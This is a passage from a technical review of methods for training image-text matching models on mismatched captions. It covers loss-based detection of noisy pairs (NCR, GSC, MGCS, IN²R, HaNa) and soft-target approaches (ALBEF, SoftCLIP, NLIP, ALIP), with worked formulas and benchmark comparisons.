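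Many current systems use speech as an input instead of a training label. Ge and colleagues train a model to describe the steps of a video from both its frames and its transcript. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online tutoring videos, supplies each clip with its transcript. When speech is an input, a badly timed sentence no longer acts as a wrong label, because the model can read the whole transcript and relate any part of it to the frames. The new risk is that the model answers from the transcript alone. *VIRA-Bench* checks for this by repeating its questions without the video, and again with the video segments shuffled and the transcript in order.

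## Finding mismatched pairs by their loss during training

A still image on a web page usually has no neighbouring sentences to choose from, so if its caption is wrong, a training method can only detect the mismatch and then ignore or repair the pair. Since 2021, many methods have used each pair's training loss to detect mismatches.

### Why mismatched pairs keep a high loss for a while

Networks tend to fit regular examples before irregular ones, which researchers call the memorisation effect. Arpit and colleagues described it for classifiers in 2017. When a network trains on thousands of beach photos with fitting captions, learning from each pair also lowers the loss on the others, so a typical pair can reach a low loss before the network has learned anything specific to it. Learning from the rest of the dataset doesn't lower the loss on a beach photo captioned "a man swings a tennis racket".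 That loss falls only once the network adjusts to that particular pair, which usually takes more passes through the data.

Early in training, matched and mismatched pairs form two groups by loss. Huang and colleagues plotted the losses for Flickr30K with 20% of captions shuffled and found that, after a first phase of training, most mismatched pairs had a higher loss than the matched ones. Longer training closes the gap because the network memorises the mismatched pairs too.

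The loss measures how irregular a pair is, not whether it is mismatched. A photo of a rare bird captioned with its Latin name may have a high loss even though the caption is correct. Conversely, the network soon learns a slogan that recurs under many beach photos, so those pairs get a low loss even though the slogan doesn't describe the photos.

### The Noisy Correspondence Rectifier

Huang and colleagues built the first method of this kind for image-text pairs, the Noisy Correspondence Rectifier (NCR). It can be added to various matching models. The main experiments use SGR, which compares 36 detected regions of an image with the words of a caption.

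SGR uses a triplet loss instead of InfoNCE. This loss requires a pair's similarity to exceed that of competing combinations by a margin $\alpha$, here 0.2. NCR starts with a warm-up, in which two networks, A and B, train on all pairs with this loss:

$$\ell_i = \sum_{j\neq i}[\alpha - s_{ii} + s_{ij}]_+ + \sum_{j\neq i}[\alpha - s_{ii} + s_{ji}]_+$$

Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the batch of three from the start of this report, the beach photo has a similarity of 0.05 to its caption, "share some with your friends!", and similarities of 0.10 and 0.15 to the other two captions. Its caption has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the other photos. The four terms are 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, so the loss is 0.95. The cat and tennis pairs have zero loss because the similarity within each pair is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity of its photo to any other caption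 or its caption to any other photo.

After the warm-up, each epoch begins by sorting the pairs. NCR fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of the whole dataset, one for low losses and one for high losses. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the shares of the two curves and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ their heights at a given loss, the probability that a pair is clean is

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_1\phi_1(\ell_i)}{\beta_1\phi_1(\ell_i)+\beta_2\phi_2(\ell_i)}$$

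where curve 1 is the one with the lower mean. Pairs with $w_i$ of at least 0.5 go into the clean set and the rest into the noisy set. The beach pair, with its loss of 0.95, would get a $w_i$ near 0. Each network sorts the data for the other. If a network sorted its own data, any mismatched pair that it had begun to memorise would look clean to it, and it would go on to memorise the pair further.

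NCR then gives each pair a new label between 0 and 1. It first calculates how far the pair's similarity exceeds the average of its competitors:

$$d_i = s_{ii} - \tfrac12\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i}s_{ij} + \operatorname{mean}_{j\neq i}s_{ji}\Big)$$

The prediction $P_i$ is $d_i$ divided by the average lead of the top 10% of pairs, limited to the range from 0 to 1. This avoids choosing a similarity threshold by hand, but it assumes that at least a tenth of the pairs match. The new label $\hat y_i$ depends on the set:

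$$\hat y_i = w_i + (1-w_i)P_i \ \text{ (clean)}, \qquad \hat y_i = \tfrac12\big(P_i^A+P_i^B\big) \ \text{ (noisy)}$$

For the beach pair, $d_i$ is 0.05 − 0.0875, which is negative, so the prediction is 0. If both networks agree, the label is also 0.

Finally, the label sets the margin, and the loss keeps only the strongest competitor in each direction:

$$\hat\alpha_i = \frac{10^{\hat y_i}-1}{9}\,\alpha, \qquad L_i = \big[\hat\alpha_i - s_{ii} + \max_{j\neq i}s_{ij}\big]_+ + \big[\hat\alpha_i - s_{ii}+\max_{j\neq i}s_{ji}\big]_+$$

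A label of 1 gives the full margin of 0.2, a label of 0.5 gives 0.048, and a label of 0 gives no margin. The beach pair's loss is 0.10 with no margin and 0.50 with the full margin.

But a pair with a margin of zero still affects training. The slope of $[x]_+$ is the same for every positive $x$, so the first term pulls the slogan towards the beach photo at full strength until the slogan is as similar to the photo as the best competing caption is. This may be one reason the method fails when most pairs are wrong. Qin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-modal Active Complementary Learning with Self-refining Correspondence*, also blame the soft margin, along with inaccurate labels, for NCR's limited robustness at high noise.

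### Results at each shuffled fraction

Huang and colleagues shuffled 0%, 20% or 50% of the training captions in Flickr30K and MS-COCO. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct caption first among the captions of 1,000 test images. The middle row shows SGR trained with all the shuffled pairs removed, which requires knowing which pairs were shuffled.

| Image-to-caption R@1 | Flickr30K 0% | 20% | 50% | MS-COCO 0% | 20% | 50% |
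|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | 75.2 | 62.8 | 36.9 | 78.0 | 67.8 | 60.6 |
| SGR, shuffled pairs removed | – | 72.8 | 69.8 | – | 75.4 | 71.7 |
| NCR | 77.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 74.6 |

The pattern was the same for image retrieval. On Flickr30K, SGR's R@1 fell from 56.2% with intact data to 29.3% with half the captions shuffled, while NCR's fell from 59.6% to 54.3%.

Removing the wrong pairs halved the data but lowered SGR's score on Flickr30K by only about five points, whereas keeping them lowered it by 38. NCR, trained with the shuffled pairs, even did better than SGR trained without them. This lead may come from NCR averaging the similarities of two networks at test time, while SGR has only one, so it doesn't show that NCR learned anything useful from the shuffled pairs. With no shuffling, NCR already led SGR by 2.1 points on Flickr30K, about the same as its 2.2-point lead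 over SGR trained on the cleaned data when 20% of pairs were shuffled. On MS-COCO, its lead without shuffling was only 0.7 points, so the second network explains less there.

Huang and colleagues also helped the baseline, SGR, in the shuffled tests by first training it against all competitors. SGR normally trains against the strongest competitor from the start, which makes it very sensitive to wrong pairs.

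Their test on real web data used a random subset of 150,000 training pairs from Conceptual Captions. Ordinary SGR ranked the correct caption first for 11.3% of images, SGR with the gentler start for 35.0%, and NCR for 39.5%. For image search, the figures were 13.1%, 34.9% and 40.3%. Most of NCR's improvement over ordinary SGR thus came from the gentler start, before any sorting of pairs.

### CLIP's collapse under fine-tuning

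The same paper first reported the CLIP fine-tuning results that *ReCon* also gives, including an image-to-caption R@1 of 21.4% on MS-COCO with 20% of captions shuffled. NCR reached 56.9% on the same 5,000-image test. Huang and colleagues concluded that handling mismatches requires a suitable algorithm, not just more data.

They fine-tuned CLIP for 32 epochs with unofficial code, and this seems to have caused most of the damage. Zhong and colleagues reprint results from Zhang, Li and Ye (2024) for the same CLIP model on the same test. Each figure below is the mean R@1 over both search directions.

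| Model | No fine-tuning | 20% shuffled | 50% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues | 40.3 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned by Zhang and colleagues | 40.3 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| NCR, trained on MS-COCO | – | 48.8 | 45.5 |

In the later run, fine-tuning on data with half the captions shuffled still improved CLIP slightly. With 20% shuffled, NCR's lead shrank from about 31 points to less than two. The collapse was therefore due more to one way of fine-tuning than to CLIP's sensitivity to wrong pairs.

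### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

NCR judges a pair by the similarity of its image and text, which is exactly what training on a wrong pair distorts. Several later methods also look at similarities within each modality. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Noisy Correspondence by Geometrical Structure Consistency Learning*, introduced such a check in a method called GSC. It lists an image's similarities to the other images in the batch and its caption's similarities to the other captions. If the pair matches, the two lists should look alike. Here is an example with invented numbers:

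| | Second beach pair | Cat pair | Tennis pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach photo, compared with photos | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "waves on an empty beach", compared with captions | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "share some with your friends!", compared with captions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The cosine similarity between the photo's list and the caption's list is 0.99 for the fitting caption and 0.64 for the slogan. GSC fits two bell curves to these similarities to get a probability that the pair is clean. It also calculates the pair's softmax probability $p_{ii}$, averaged over both directions. The smaller of the two probabilities becomes the pair's label and multiplies its loss, so a label of 0 makes its loss zero.

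On Flickr30K with 40% of captions shuffled, about 96% of pairs were sorted correctly using the softmax probability, 91% using the comparison of lists, and 98% using both. Removing the within-modality part lowered image-to-caption R@1 from 76.5% to 72.3%. GSC also works with a single network, but its R@1 was then 73.0%.

Wang, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Modality Gap Direction Correction*, question the small-loss rule. They trained image classifiers and image-text models with similar contrastive losses and plotted the losses of clean and noisy examples. The two groups separated well in classification but overlapped more in image-text matching. They attribute the overlap to the modality gap, the tendency of image vectors and text vectors to lie in different regions even when they match. A caption can then be closer to the wrong image than to its own. They show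 the overlap in plots but do not count how many pairs the rule misclassifies. False negatives may also contribute, since a correct but generic caption such as "a man with a tennis racquet" also fits other images and therefore has a high loss.

Modality Gap Corrected Similarity (MGCS) subtracts the caption's vector from the image's vector to get the direction in which the two differ. It averages the same differences over the five most similar images, then multiplies the pair's similarity by the cosine between the pair's own difference and this average. The similarity hardly changes if the caption differs from its photo in the way that captions of similar photos do, and falls if it differs in another direction.

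To show that such a typical direction exists, the team measured the angles between the differences for several captions of one image. The angles varied by 6 to 7 degrees, compared with 52 for a "uniform" baseline, which assumes that every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely. But in a space with many dimensions, nearly all random directions are close to right angles to each other. With 1,000 dimensions, their angles vary by only about 2 degrees, so the small spread is not evidence of a shared direction.

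The correction still helps in practice. On Flickr30K with 20% of captions shuffled, it raised image-to-caption R@1 from 79.8% to 82.2% and lengthened each training step from 4.6 to 6.8 seconds. Skipping the warm-up, which MGCS takes from NCR, cut R@1 to 7.9%, because without it the networks have no useful losses to sort pairs by.

### Replacing the wrong caption

Because the dataset may not contain the right caption for a mismatched photo, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Modal Neighbors Never Lie*, construct a substitute from the captions of similar photos. Their method, IN²R, first sorts pairs by loss, as NCR does. Each of its two networks also keeps a memory of confidently clean pairs. For a photo with a suspect caption, IN²R proceeds in four steps:

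1. It finds the five most similar photos in the other network's memory.
2. It takes the vectors of their captions and treats them as a small graph in which every caption is connected to every other.
3. An attention layer lets the five vectors adjust to one another, giving more weight to those that agree, and averages the results.
4. The similarity of this average to each caption in the batch, after a softmax, becomes the photo's training target.

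The same procedure finds a substitute image for a suspect caption. The team compared it with simpler treatments on Flickr30K with 60% of captions shuffled:

| Treatment of suspect pairs | Image-to-caption R@1 | Caption-to-image R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 70.0 | 50.6 |
| Caption of the most similar photo | 73.1 | 53.3 |
| Plain average of five captions | 74.0 | 55.1 |
| Attention, then average | 75.1 | 56.5 |

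Borrowing a single caption produced more than half of the improvement. When the networks searched their own memories instead of each other's, image-to-caption R@1 fell to 72.5%, presumably because each network reinforced its own errors. An average of captions can teach the model only what similar photos have in common, so for a beach photo the average can supply "beach" but not the red umbrella in the corner.

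Qin and colleagues instead deal with accumulated errors by restarting the network from random weights several times during training and carrying over only the estimated labels. Each restart erases the pairs the network has memorised, while the labels preserve what it learned about them in the previous round.

### HaNa: difficulty weights and detected mismatches as negatives

HaNa, the method of Zhong and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP instead of training a matching model on fixed image features. It multiplies each pair's InfoNCE loss by a running average of the pair's image-to-text and text-to-image softmax probabilities. Each epoch's probabilities make up 20% of the updated average.

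The effect follows from the pull on a pair, which is $1-p$ without the weights and about $p(1-p)$ with a weight of about $p$. Without the weights, a mismatched pair with a probability of 0.001 pulls about ten times as hard as a matched pair at 0.9. With them, the pulls are 0.001 and 0.09, so the matched pair pulls ninety times as hard. The pull is strongest, at 0.25, for pairs with a probability of one half. The weight also depends on difficulty among clean pairs, and the hardest ones have little influence because their low probabilities make them look like mismatched pairs.

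Zhong and colleagues object that detected mismatches then contribute almost nothing to training. HaNa therefore sorts pairs by loss with the same two-curve mixture as NCR and uses the suspect pairs as extra negatives. A penalty that rises steeply once similarity exceeds 0.2 pushes apart the image and text in each suspect pair, along with all the off-diagonal combinations. Mistaking a correct pair for a mismatch does less damage than in NCR, because the pair is one negative among many.

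Most of HaNa's benefit comes from the weights. On Flickr30K with 40% of captions shuffled, its image-to-caption R@1 was 88.5%. Without the weights it was 76.0%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuned CLIP. Giving every pair in the clean set a weight of 1 lowered the score only to 86.5%, and leaving out the extra negatives lowered it only to 87.3%.

### How the methods compare

The next table gives image-to-caption R@1. Most papers that use the 150,000-pair subset of Conceptual Captions test on another 1,000 pairs from that dataset. The NCR results with shuffled captions come from a rerun by Wang, Gu and Yang.

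| Method | Flickr30K 20% | 40% | 60% | MS-COCO 60% | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCR (2021) | 75.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 39.5 |
| GSC (2024) | 78.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 42.1 |
| MGCS (2026) | 82.2 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| IN²R (2026) | 80.0 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 45.2 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.3 | 76.2 | 66.3 | 67.0 | – |
| HaNa (2026), based on CLIP | 89.0 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 80.8 | – |

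At 20% noise on Flickr30K, CLIP without any special treatment for noise matches the best method that starts from fixed image features at finding captions, so HaNa's lead over those methods on this small dataset comes largely from CLIP's pretraining. On MS-COCO, which has about four times as many images, MGCS does as well as HaNa at finding captions, but HaNa is 4.5 points better at finding images.

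The differences between methods are not much larger than the differences between reported results for the same method. For NCR on Flickr30K with 40% noise, Zhao and colleagues report 68.1%, Wang, Gu and Yang 73.5%, and Liu, Feng and colleagues 75.3%. At 60% noise, Zhao and colleagues report that NCR collapses to 13.9% on Flickr30K and to 0.1%, or chance level, on MS-COCO. Zhong and colleagues repeat these figures, but two other teams report about 70% and 73%, so NCR does not always collapse at this noise level. At 80% noise, Liu, Feng and colleagues found that NCR did collapse, to 1.5% and 0.1%, while IN²R still reached 68.5% and 73.2%.

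Some baselines are also wrong. Zhao and colleagues' table lists an untreated model, SGRAF, at 72.8% with 20% noise and 8.3% with 40%. Its entire row for 20% is identical to Huang and colleagues' results for SGR with the shuffled pairs removed, so at least part of the apparent drop is due to a copying error.

### Are shuffled captions too easy to spot?

A random caption usually has a different subject from the photo, so a model can reject it from the main topic alone. CLIP typically gives matched pairs a similarity of about 0.3 and mismatched ones about 0.1. In *Robust Noisy Correspondence Learning via Self-Drop and Dual-Weight*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore discarded every pair at or below 0.2 before fine-tuning. With 20% of captions shuffled, this lost only about 1% of the clean pairs. This rule and a recalculation of the similarities at each epoch were enough to raise CLIP's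 image-to-caption R@1 on Flickr30K with 40% noise from 76.2% to 85.8%, close to HaNa's 88.5%.

Web captions are often wrong only in part, like the "family walking on a beach" caption that NCR marked as noise, and there are no labels showing which pairs are mismatched to check the methods against. Improvements on web data are also smaller. NCR beat SGR with the gentler start by 12.2 points on Flickr30K with 20% noise but by 4.5 on Conceptual Captions. HaNa beat fine-tuned CLIP by 12.3 points on Flickr30K with 40% noise but by 5.6 on a similar Conceptual Captions subset of about 120,000 pairs.

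This gap may exist because Conceptual Captions contains fewer mismatched pairs, so it doesn't prove that real mismatches are harder to detect. Researchers don't know the rate, but *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Self-Reinforcing Errors Mitigation* (2023) estimates it at about 20%, the upper end of the usual 3% to 20% range. Some of the test pairs are probably mismatched too, which lowers the score of a model that correctly rejects them.

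One argument for shuffling captions to simulate noise is that the four methods trained on fixed features rank in nearly the same order on Conceptual Captions as on Flickr30K with 60% noise. Shuffled captions can also be harder to detect than naturally occurring bad ones, because each is a fluent description of some photo, while a caption like "share some with your friends!" is recognisably bad without looking at the image.

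The noise rates and random shuffling are harder to defend. *Robust Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval with Noisy Correspondence* (2026) tests components of its method at 80% noise, four times the highest common estimate for Conceptual Captions. Qin and colleagues assume that every wrong caption is equally likely when they prove that their loss tolerates noise. On the web, some wrong captions recur, and a loss-based method is likely to treat those as clean. Even the standard noise percentages are not fully comparable, because some papers shuffle captions and others shuffle images, as *Disentangled Noisy Correspondence Learning* (2024) notes.

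A harder test would use wrong captions that closely resemble the right ones, and it would be easy to build. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), which concerns the reliability of trained models, pairs each visual input with the wrong text most similar to its correct text. For example, an image of a tennis player might get a caption about a different tennis player. Training on such pairs would show whether the loss still separates matched from mismatched pairs when the wrong caption is on the right topic.

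### From thousands of pairs to billions

The training sets in these experiments contain about 30,000 to 150,000 images, while CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs. NCR needs repeated passes over the data so that it can return to a pair after sorting it. It also needs two networks, which doubles the computation. That is practical for a model that trains on one graphics card, but not for most pretraining runs. Liu, Dong and colleagues add that the model already fits some of the wrong pairs during the warm-up.

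Fine-tuning experiments with CLIP need less compute than pretraining, but they do not show how much better the model would have been if its pretraining had ignored the mismatched pairs. CLIP can recognise a shuffled caption because it has already learned from hundreds of millions of web pairs, including mismatched ones. The experiments therefore show how to protect a good model from a small, noisy dataset.

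*Captured by Captions*, by Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, found that CLIP memorised miscaptioned pairs more than others, which is some evidence that the signal exists in pretraining. Average memorisation was only slightly higher in a larger model (0.457, compared with 0.438). Training in a single pass has an advantage for detection, because the network is seeing each pair for the first time and cannot have memorised it. A second network to guard against memorised errors may therefore be unnecessary. For the same reason, wrong pairs probably do less harm in a single pass, which leaves less for these methods to repair.

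HaNa's weights would be the easiest part to transfer, because every batch already produces the softmax probabilities. HaNa also uses a running average, which requires repeated passes over the data, but it still reached 87.6% without the average, compared with 88.5% with it. The weights could not be used from the start of training, because an untrained CLIP gives every pair a probability of about 1 in 32,768, and the weights would then almost stop the model from learning.

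Large batches can also make the method down-weight correct pairs. At the MS-COCO rate of false negatives, HaNa's batch of 256 contains on average less than one other image that fits a given caption, but a batch of 32,768 contains about fifty. A correct pair would then share its probability with all of them and could reach at most about 0.02. Its loss would be 3.9 and its weight 0.02, so the method would treat it almost like a mismatch. The problem is presumably smaller for web photos, but none of these experiments used batches large enough to measure it.

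## Softer targets and weights for doubtful pairs

InfoNCE assumes that a photo's own caption fits and that no other caption in the batch does. Both assumptions fail for some pairs, and methods that sort pairs by loss mostly address the first. Soft targets relax both by replacing the 1 for the photo's own caption and the 0 for all others with probabilities that can be spread over several captions.

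### Two kinds of error in one row

A false positive is a mismatched pair with a target of 1, and a false negative is a matching pair with a target of 0. The share of false positives depends only on the dataset, but the number of false negatives grows with the batch size. At the MS-COCO rate of false negatives, which is probably too high for web photos, a caption would fit about 3 other images in a batch of 2,048 and about 50 in a CLIP batch.

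Here is a batch of three in which two captions fit the first photo. The arrows show where a soft target differs from the hard one:

| | "a man swings a tennis racket" | "a tennis player on a clay court" | "a black cat asleep on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| man playing tennis | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 |
| woman playing tennis | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are the targets for finding a caption. Finding an image needs its own set, in which each column adds up to one, so the clay-court caption would have a target of 0.5 for each tennis photo.

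With a target $q_{ij}$ in place of the hard label, the loss for a row is $-\sum_j q_{ij}\log p_{ij}$, and its derivative with respect to a scaled score is $p_{ij}-q_{ij}$. If the first photo has a similarity of 0.30 to both tennis captions and 0.10 to the cat caption, the probabilities at a temperature of 0.1 are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The hard label pushes the clay-court caption away with a strength of 0.47, although that caption describes the photo correctly. The soft target pulls both tennis captions closer with a strength of 0.03 and still pushes the cat caption away with a strength of 0.06.

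Knowing which captions should get the halves is the hard part. An earlier model, PyramidCLIP, took 0.2 from the found caption and divided it equally among the others. This is label smoothing, which is standard for classifiers. In a batch of 2,048, each of the other captions gets about 0.0001, so the cat caption gets as much as the clay-court one. The methods below are attempts to choose better targets.

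### Targets from the model itself

Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, took the numbers from a slowly changing copy of the model. Their model, ALBEF, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained with a contrastive loss, and a third encoder that combines the two outputs. After each training step, every weight $\theta'$ of the copy moves slightly towards the current weight $\theta$:

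$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.995\,\theta' + 0.005\,\theta$$

The copy computes its own softmax probabilities $q_{ij}$ for each image and caption, and the training target becomes a mixture:

$$\text{target}_{ij} = (1-\alpha)\,y_{ij} + \alpha\,q_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the hard label, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 during the first epoch. Li and colleagues call this momentum distillation. If a beach photo comes with a slogan, the slogan keeps a target of at least 0.6, and up to 0.4 can go to captions that the copy scores as a better fit. In one of the paper's examples, the copy gives high scores to texts that mention a "young woman", whom the text paired with the image does not mention.

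ALBEF trains in batches of 512 but compares each item with a queue of 65,536 recently computed vectors. At the MS-COCO rate, that queue would hold nearly a hundred images that fit each caption, so false negatives can be common even when batches are small.

In 2022, Andonian, Chen and Hamid proposed a version without the second copy, called progressive self-distillation. *Metric Learning with Progressive Self-Distillation for Audio-Visual Embedding Learning* (2025) describes the procedure and applies it to sound and video. In each batch of $N$ pairs, $\lfloor rN\rfloor$ pairs chosen at random keep their hard labels. The network learns from these in the ordinary way, then predicts soft labels for the remaining pairs and learns from those. The fraction $r$ falls during training, so the network increasingly relies on its own predictions.

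Because the split is random, a pair's average target over many batches is roughly $r\,y_{ij} + (1-r)\,q_{ij}$. Lowering $r$ therefore has much the same effect as raising $\alpha$ in ALBEF. The main difference is that the predictions here come from the current network, while ALBEF's come from a moving average of the network's past weights.

### Targets from similarity within a modality

If two photos look alike, the caption of one probably fits the other to some extent. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SoftCLIP*, turned this into a target. A pretrained object detector finds ten objects in each photo and names them, with attributes such as colour. The encoders turn the detected regions of photo $i$ into a vector $r_i$, and the target for finding its caption is

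$$\text{target}_{ij} = (1-\beta)\,y_{ij} + \beta\,\frac{\exp(r_i\cdot r_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(r_i\cdot r_k/\tau)}, \qquad \beta = 0.3$$

The target for finding an image uses the similarity of the object names instead. Gao and colleagues also tried computing similarities from the whole photos and captions. This worked less well, they suggest, because those similarities are unreliable early in training and miss local detail.

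The formula softens the targets less than it seems to. Every photo has a similarity of 1 to itself. At a temperature of 0.07, another photo with a similarity of 0.8 gets only 6% as much weight as the photo itself, and multiplying by $\beta$ reduces its target to less than 0.02. SoftCLIP therefore adds a second loss that leaves out the caption found with the photo, rescales the remaining targets and predictions so that each set adds up to one, and compares them. This second loss also helps with false positives. If a beach photo has a slogan for a caption, the model can still learn from this loss that other beach captions suit the photo better than cat captions do.

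Srinivasa, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *CWCL*, used a frozen image encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, to measure how similar each photo in a batch is to a caption's own photo. A photo with cosine similarity $c$ gets a weight of $(1+c)/2$ in the caption's target, and the weights for each caption are then scaled to add up to one. Even an unrelated photo, with $c = 0$, gets half as much weight as the caption's own, so in a large batch nearly all of the target would lie on other photos. Training keeps the ordinary hard targets for matching a photo to its caption, which presumably preserves the link between the two. With CC12M and the Flickr dataset YFCC15M combined as training data, they report gains of 5 to 8 percentage points in zero-shot image classification over earlier methods.

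### More smoothing for more doubtful pairs

The targets so far ignore how likely a pair is to be mismatched. *NLIP* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2022) estimates this after five epochs of ordinary training by fitting the same two-curve mixture to the losses as the Noisy Correspondence Rectifier (NCR), which gives each pair a probability $\varepsilon_i$ of being mismatched. The amount of smoothing is $w_i = 0.5\,\varepsilon_i$. A certainly clean pair should therefore keep a target of 1, while a certainly mismatched pair should get 0.5, with the other half divided equally among the remaining captions in the batch. If the model gives the caption in a certainly mismatched pair a probability of 0.001, the pull toward that caption would fall from 0.999 to 0.499.

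That is how the text describes the method, but the printed loss differs:

$$L_i = -\log\frac{(1-w_i)\,e^{s_{ii}}}{(1-w_i)\,e^{s_{ii}} + \frac{w_i}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size. If $w_i$ is 0, the sum in the denominator disappears and the loss is zero regardless of the similarities. The model would then learn nothing from a pair judged perfectly clean, and it would pull an image and its text together more strongly the more doubtful the pair was, which is the reverse of the stated aim. Label smoothing would put the weights outside the logarithm. The equation may be a misprint, but the description is a better guide for reimplementing NLIP.

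### Agreement with a generated caption

*ALIP* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the hard targets and changes how much each pair counts. Before training, the captioning model OFA writes a description of every image. For a Flickr photo with the text "Leisure Sunday", it wrote "A woman sitting on a step reading a book". Training uses both texts, each with its own contrastive loss, and treats agreement between the texts as a sign of quality.

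Let $S_{tc}$ be the similarity of the found text to the generated caption and $H_{tc}$ its running average over past batches. The pair's first weight is

$$W^s = \begin{cases} e^{\,2(S_{tc}-H_{tc})} & \text{if } S_{tc}\le H_{tc}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $W^s$ is below 1, at least one of the two texts is doubtful. A second weight of the same form, $W^t = e^{\,2(S_{xt}-H_{xt})}$, then compares the image's similarity to the found text with the average for found texts. The generated caption has a corresponding weight, $W^c$. The loss for the found text is multiplied by $W^sW^t$, and the loss for the generated caption by $W^sW^c$.

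These weights reduce the pull of a mismatched pair only mildly. Suppose the found text has a similarity of 0.2 to the generated caption, where the average is 0.5, and 0.1 to the image, where the average is 0.25. The two weights are 0.55 and 0.74, and their product is 0.41. With that weight, a mismatched pair in the earlier example of a partly trained model would still pull four times as hard as a matched one. HaNa reduces the pull of such a pair almost to zero because it weights each pair by its own softmax probability.

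Agreement is also an imperfect sign of quality. Yang and colleagues note that OFA recognises flowers but not their species. A found text that gives only a flower's Latin name may therefore agree poorly with the generated caption "a pink flower in a garden" and receive a lower weight, although it contains more information. Weighting also does not correct false negatives, since every other caption in the row still has a target of 0.

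### How much the softening adds

ALBEF, NLIP and ALIP each combine several changes, so their headline results say little about soft targets. On Flickr30K without fine-tuning, NLIP ranks a correct caption first for 82.6% of images, compared with 53.9% for CLIP trained on the same data. ALIP reaches 70.5%, compared with 34.9%. The papers' ablations, which remove one component at a time, give a better idea:

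| Change | Training data | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF: momentum distillation in the contrastive loss | 4 million images | Flickr30K, finding captions after fine-tuning, mean of R@1, R@5 and R@10 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| SoftCLIP: all parts | 3 million pairs, 8 epochs | ImageNet, zero-shot | 16.5 | 22.1 |
| NLIP: smoothing by suspicion | 26 million pairs | Flickr30K, image-to-caption R@1 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
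| ALIP: all weights | 15 million pairs | Flickr30K, image-to-caption R@1 | 68.7 | 70.5 |

Smoothing accounts for 1.2 points of NLIP's 28.7-point lead over CLIP, and new captions add 10.4. The remaining 17.1 points were present before either was added and come from other changes, such as extra training tasks and a pretrained language model as the text encoder. ALIP's weights account for 1.8 points of its 35.6-point lead, and nearly all the rest comes with the generated captions.

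Momentum distillation also helped with ALBEF's other tasks. Using it in pretraining and fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about images from 73.8% to 74.5%. Increasing the pretraining set from 4 to 14 million images raised accuracy further, to 75.8%, although the added web data were much noisier. ALBEF also beats CLIP on Flickr30K with far less data, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of soft targets either, because Li and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on MS-COCO, and its third encoder re-ranks the best candidates.

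SoftCLIP is the exception, with a gain of 5.6 points. In the same test, uniform label smoothing, which uses no information about the images, gained 1.8 points. The detector's knowledge may explain much of the difference. The NLIP paper says that this kind of detector was trained on 2.5 million images with boxes drawn by people around the objects, and plain CLIP has no such supervision. Gao and colleagues found that how they used the detector's output made little difference. Swapping the region and name similarities left accuracy at 22.1%, and comparing regions with names instead gave 21.8% to 21.9%. They conclude that the regions and names themselves are what matter.

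The gain also depends on the image encoder. With 15 million training pairs, SoftCLIP improved image-to-caption R@1 on Flickr30K from 54.9% to 62.1% for a ResNet-50. For ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it rose from 54.9% to 56.2%, and caption-to-image R@1 stayed at 37.2%.

### When a model confirms its own errors

A model that supplies its own targets might simply repeat what it already believes. If ALBEF's copy agreed exactly with the current model, so that $q_{ij}=p_{ij}$, the derivative would be

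$$p_{ij} - \big[(1-\alpha)\,y_{ij} + \alpha\,p_{ij}\big] = (1-\alpha)(p_{ij}-y_{ij})$$

This is the ordinary derivative multiplied by 0.6, so the soft target would add no information and would only make the steps smaller. Any benefit must come from differences between the model and its copy, which smooths out chance fluctuations by averaging the model's weights over roughly the last 200 steps.

The equation also shows why the model's errors don't normally keep growing. Suppose both model and copy give a wrong caption a probability of 0.5. Its target is then 0.2, and the loss still pushes it away with a strength of 0.3, so the correction is slower but doesn't stop. The hard labels offer no such protection if the caption found with the image is wrong. Once the model has memorised a beach photo with its slogan and gives the slogan a probability of 0.99, the copy soon does too, and the soft target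 is practically the same as the hard one. Soft targets can therefore help with a mismatched pair only before the model has memorised it.

All these methods therefore keep some of the hard label, or delay the soft part until the model is reasonably good. The amount they keep affects accuracy. SoftCLIP did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and its accuracy fell steeply above 0.8, even though its targets draw on an outside detector. Progressive self-distillation carries the same risk if $r$ falls too far.

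An outside teacher does not share the model's errors but has its own. Two photos of tennis players may look nearly identical to CWCL's frozen encoder, although the caption "she serves for the match" fits only one. A soft target then creates a small false positive where the hard label was right. There is little direct evidence on how good the targets are. Li and colleagues show well-chosen examples of what their copy favours, but it would be more informative to count how often such targets agree with human judgement, for instance on the matches that Chun and colleagues collected.

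### Unlearning mismatches in a trained model

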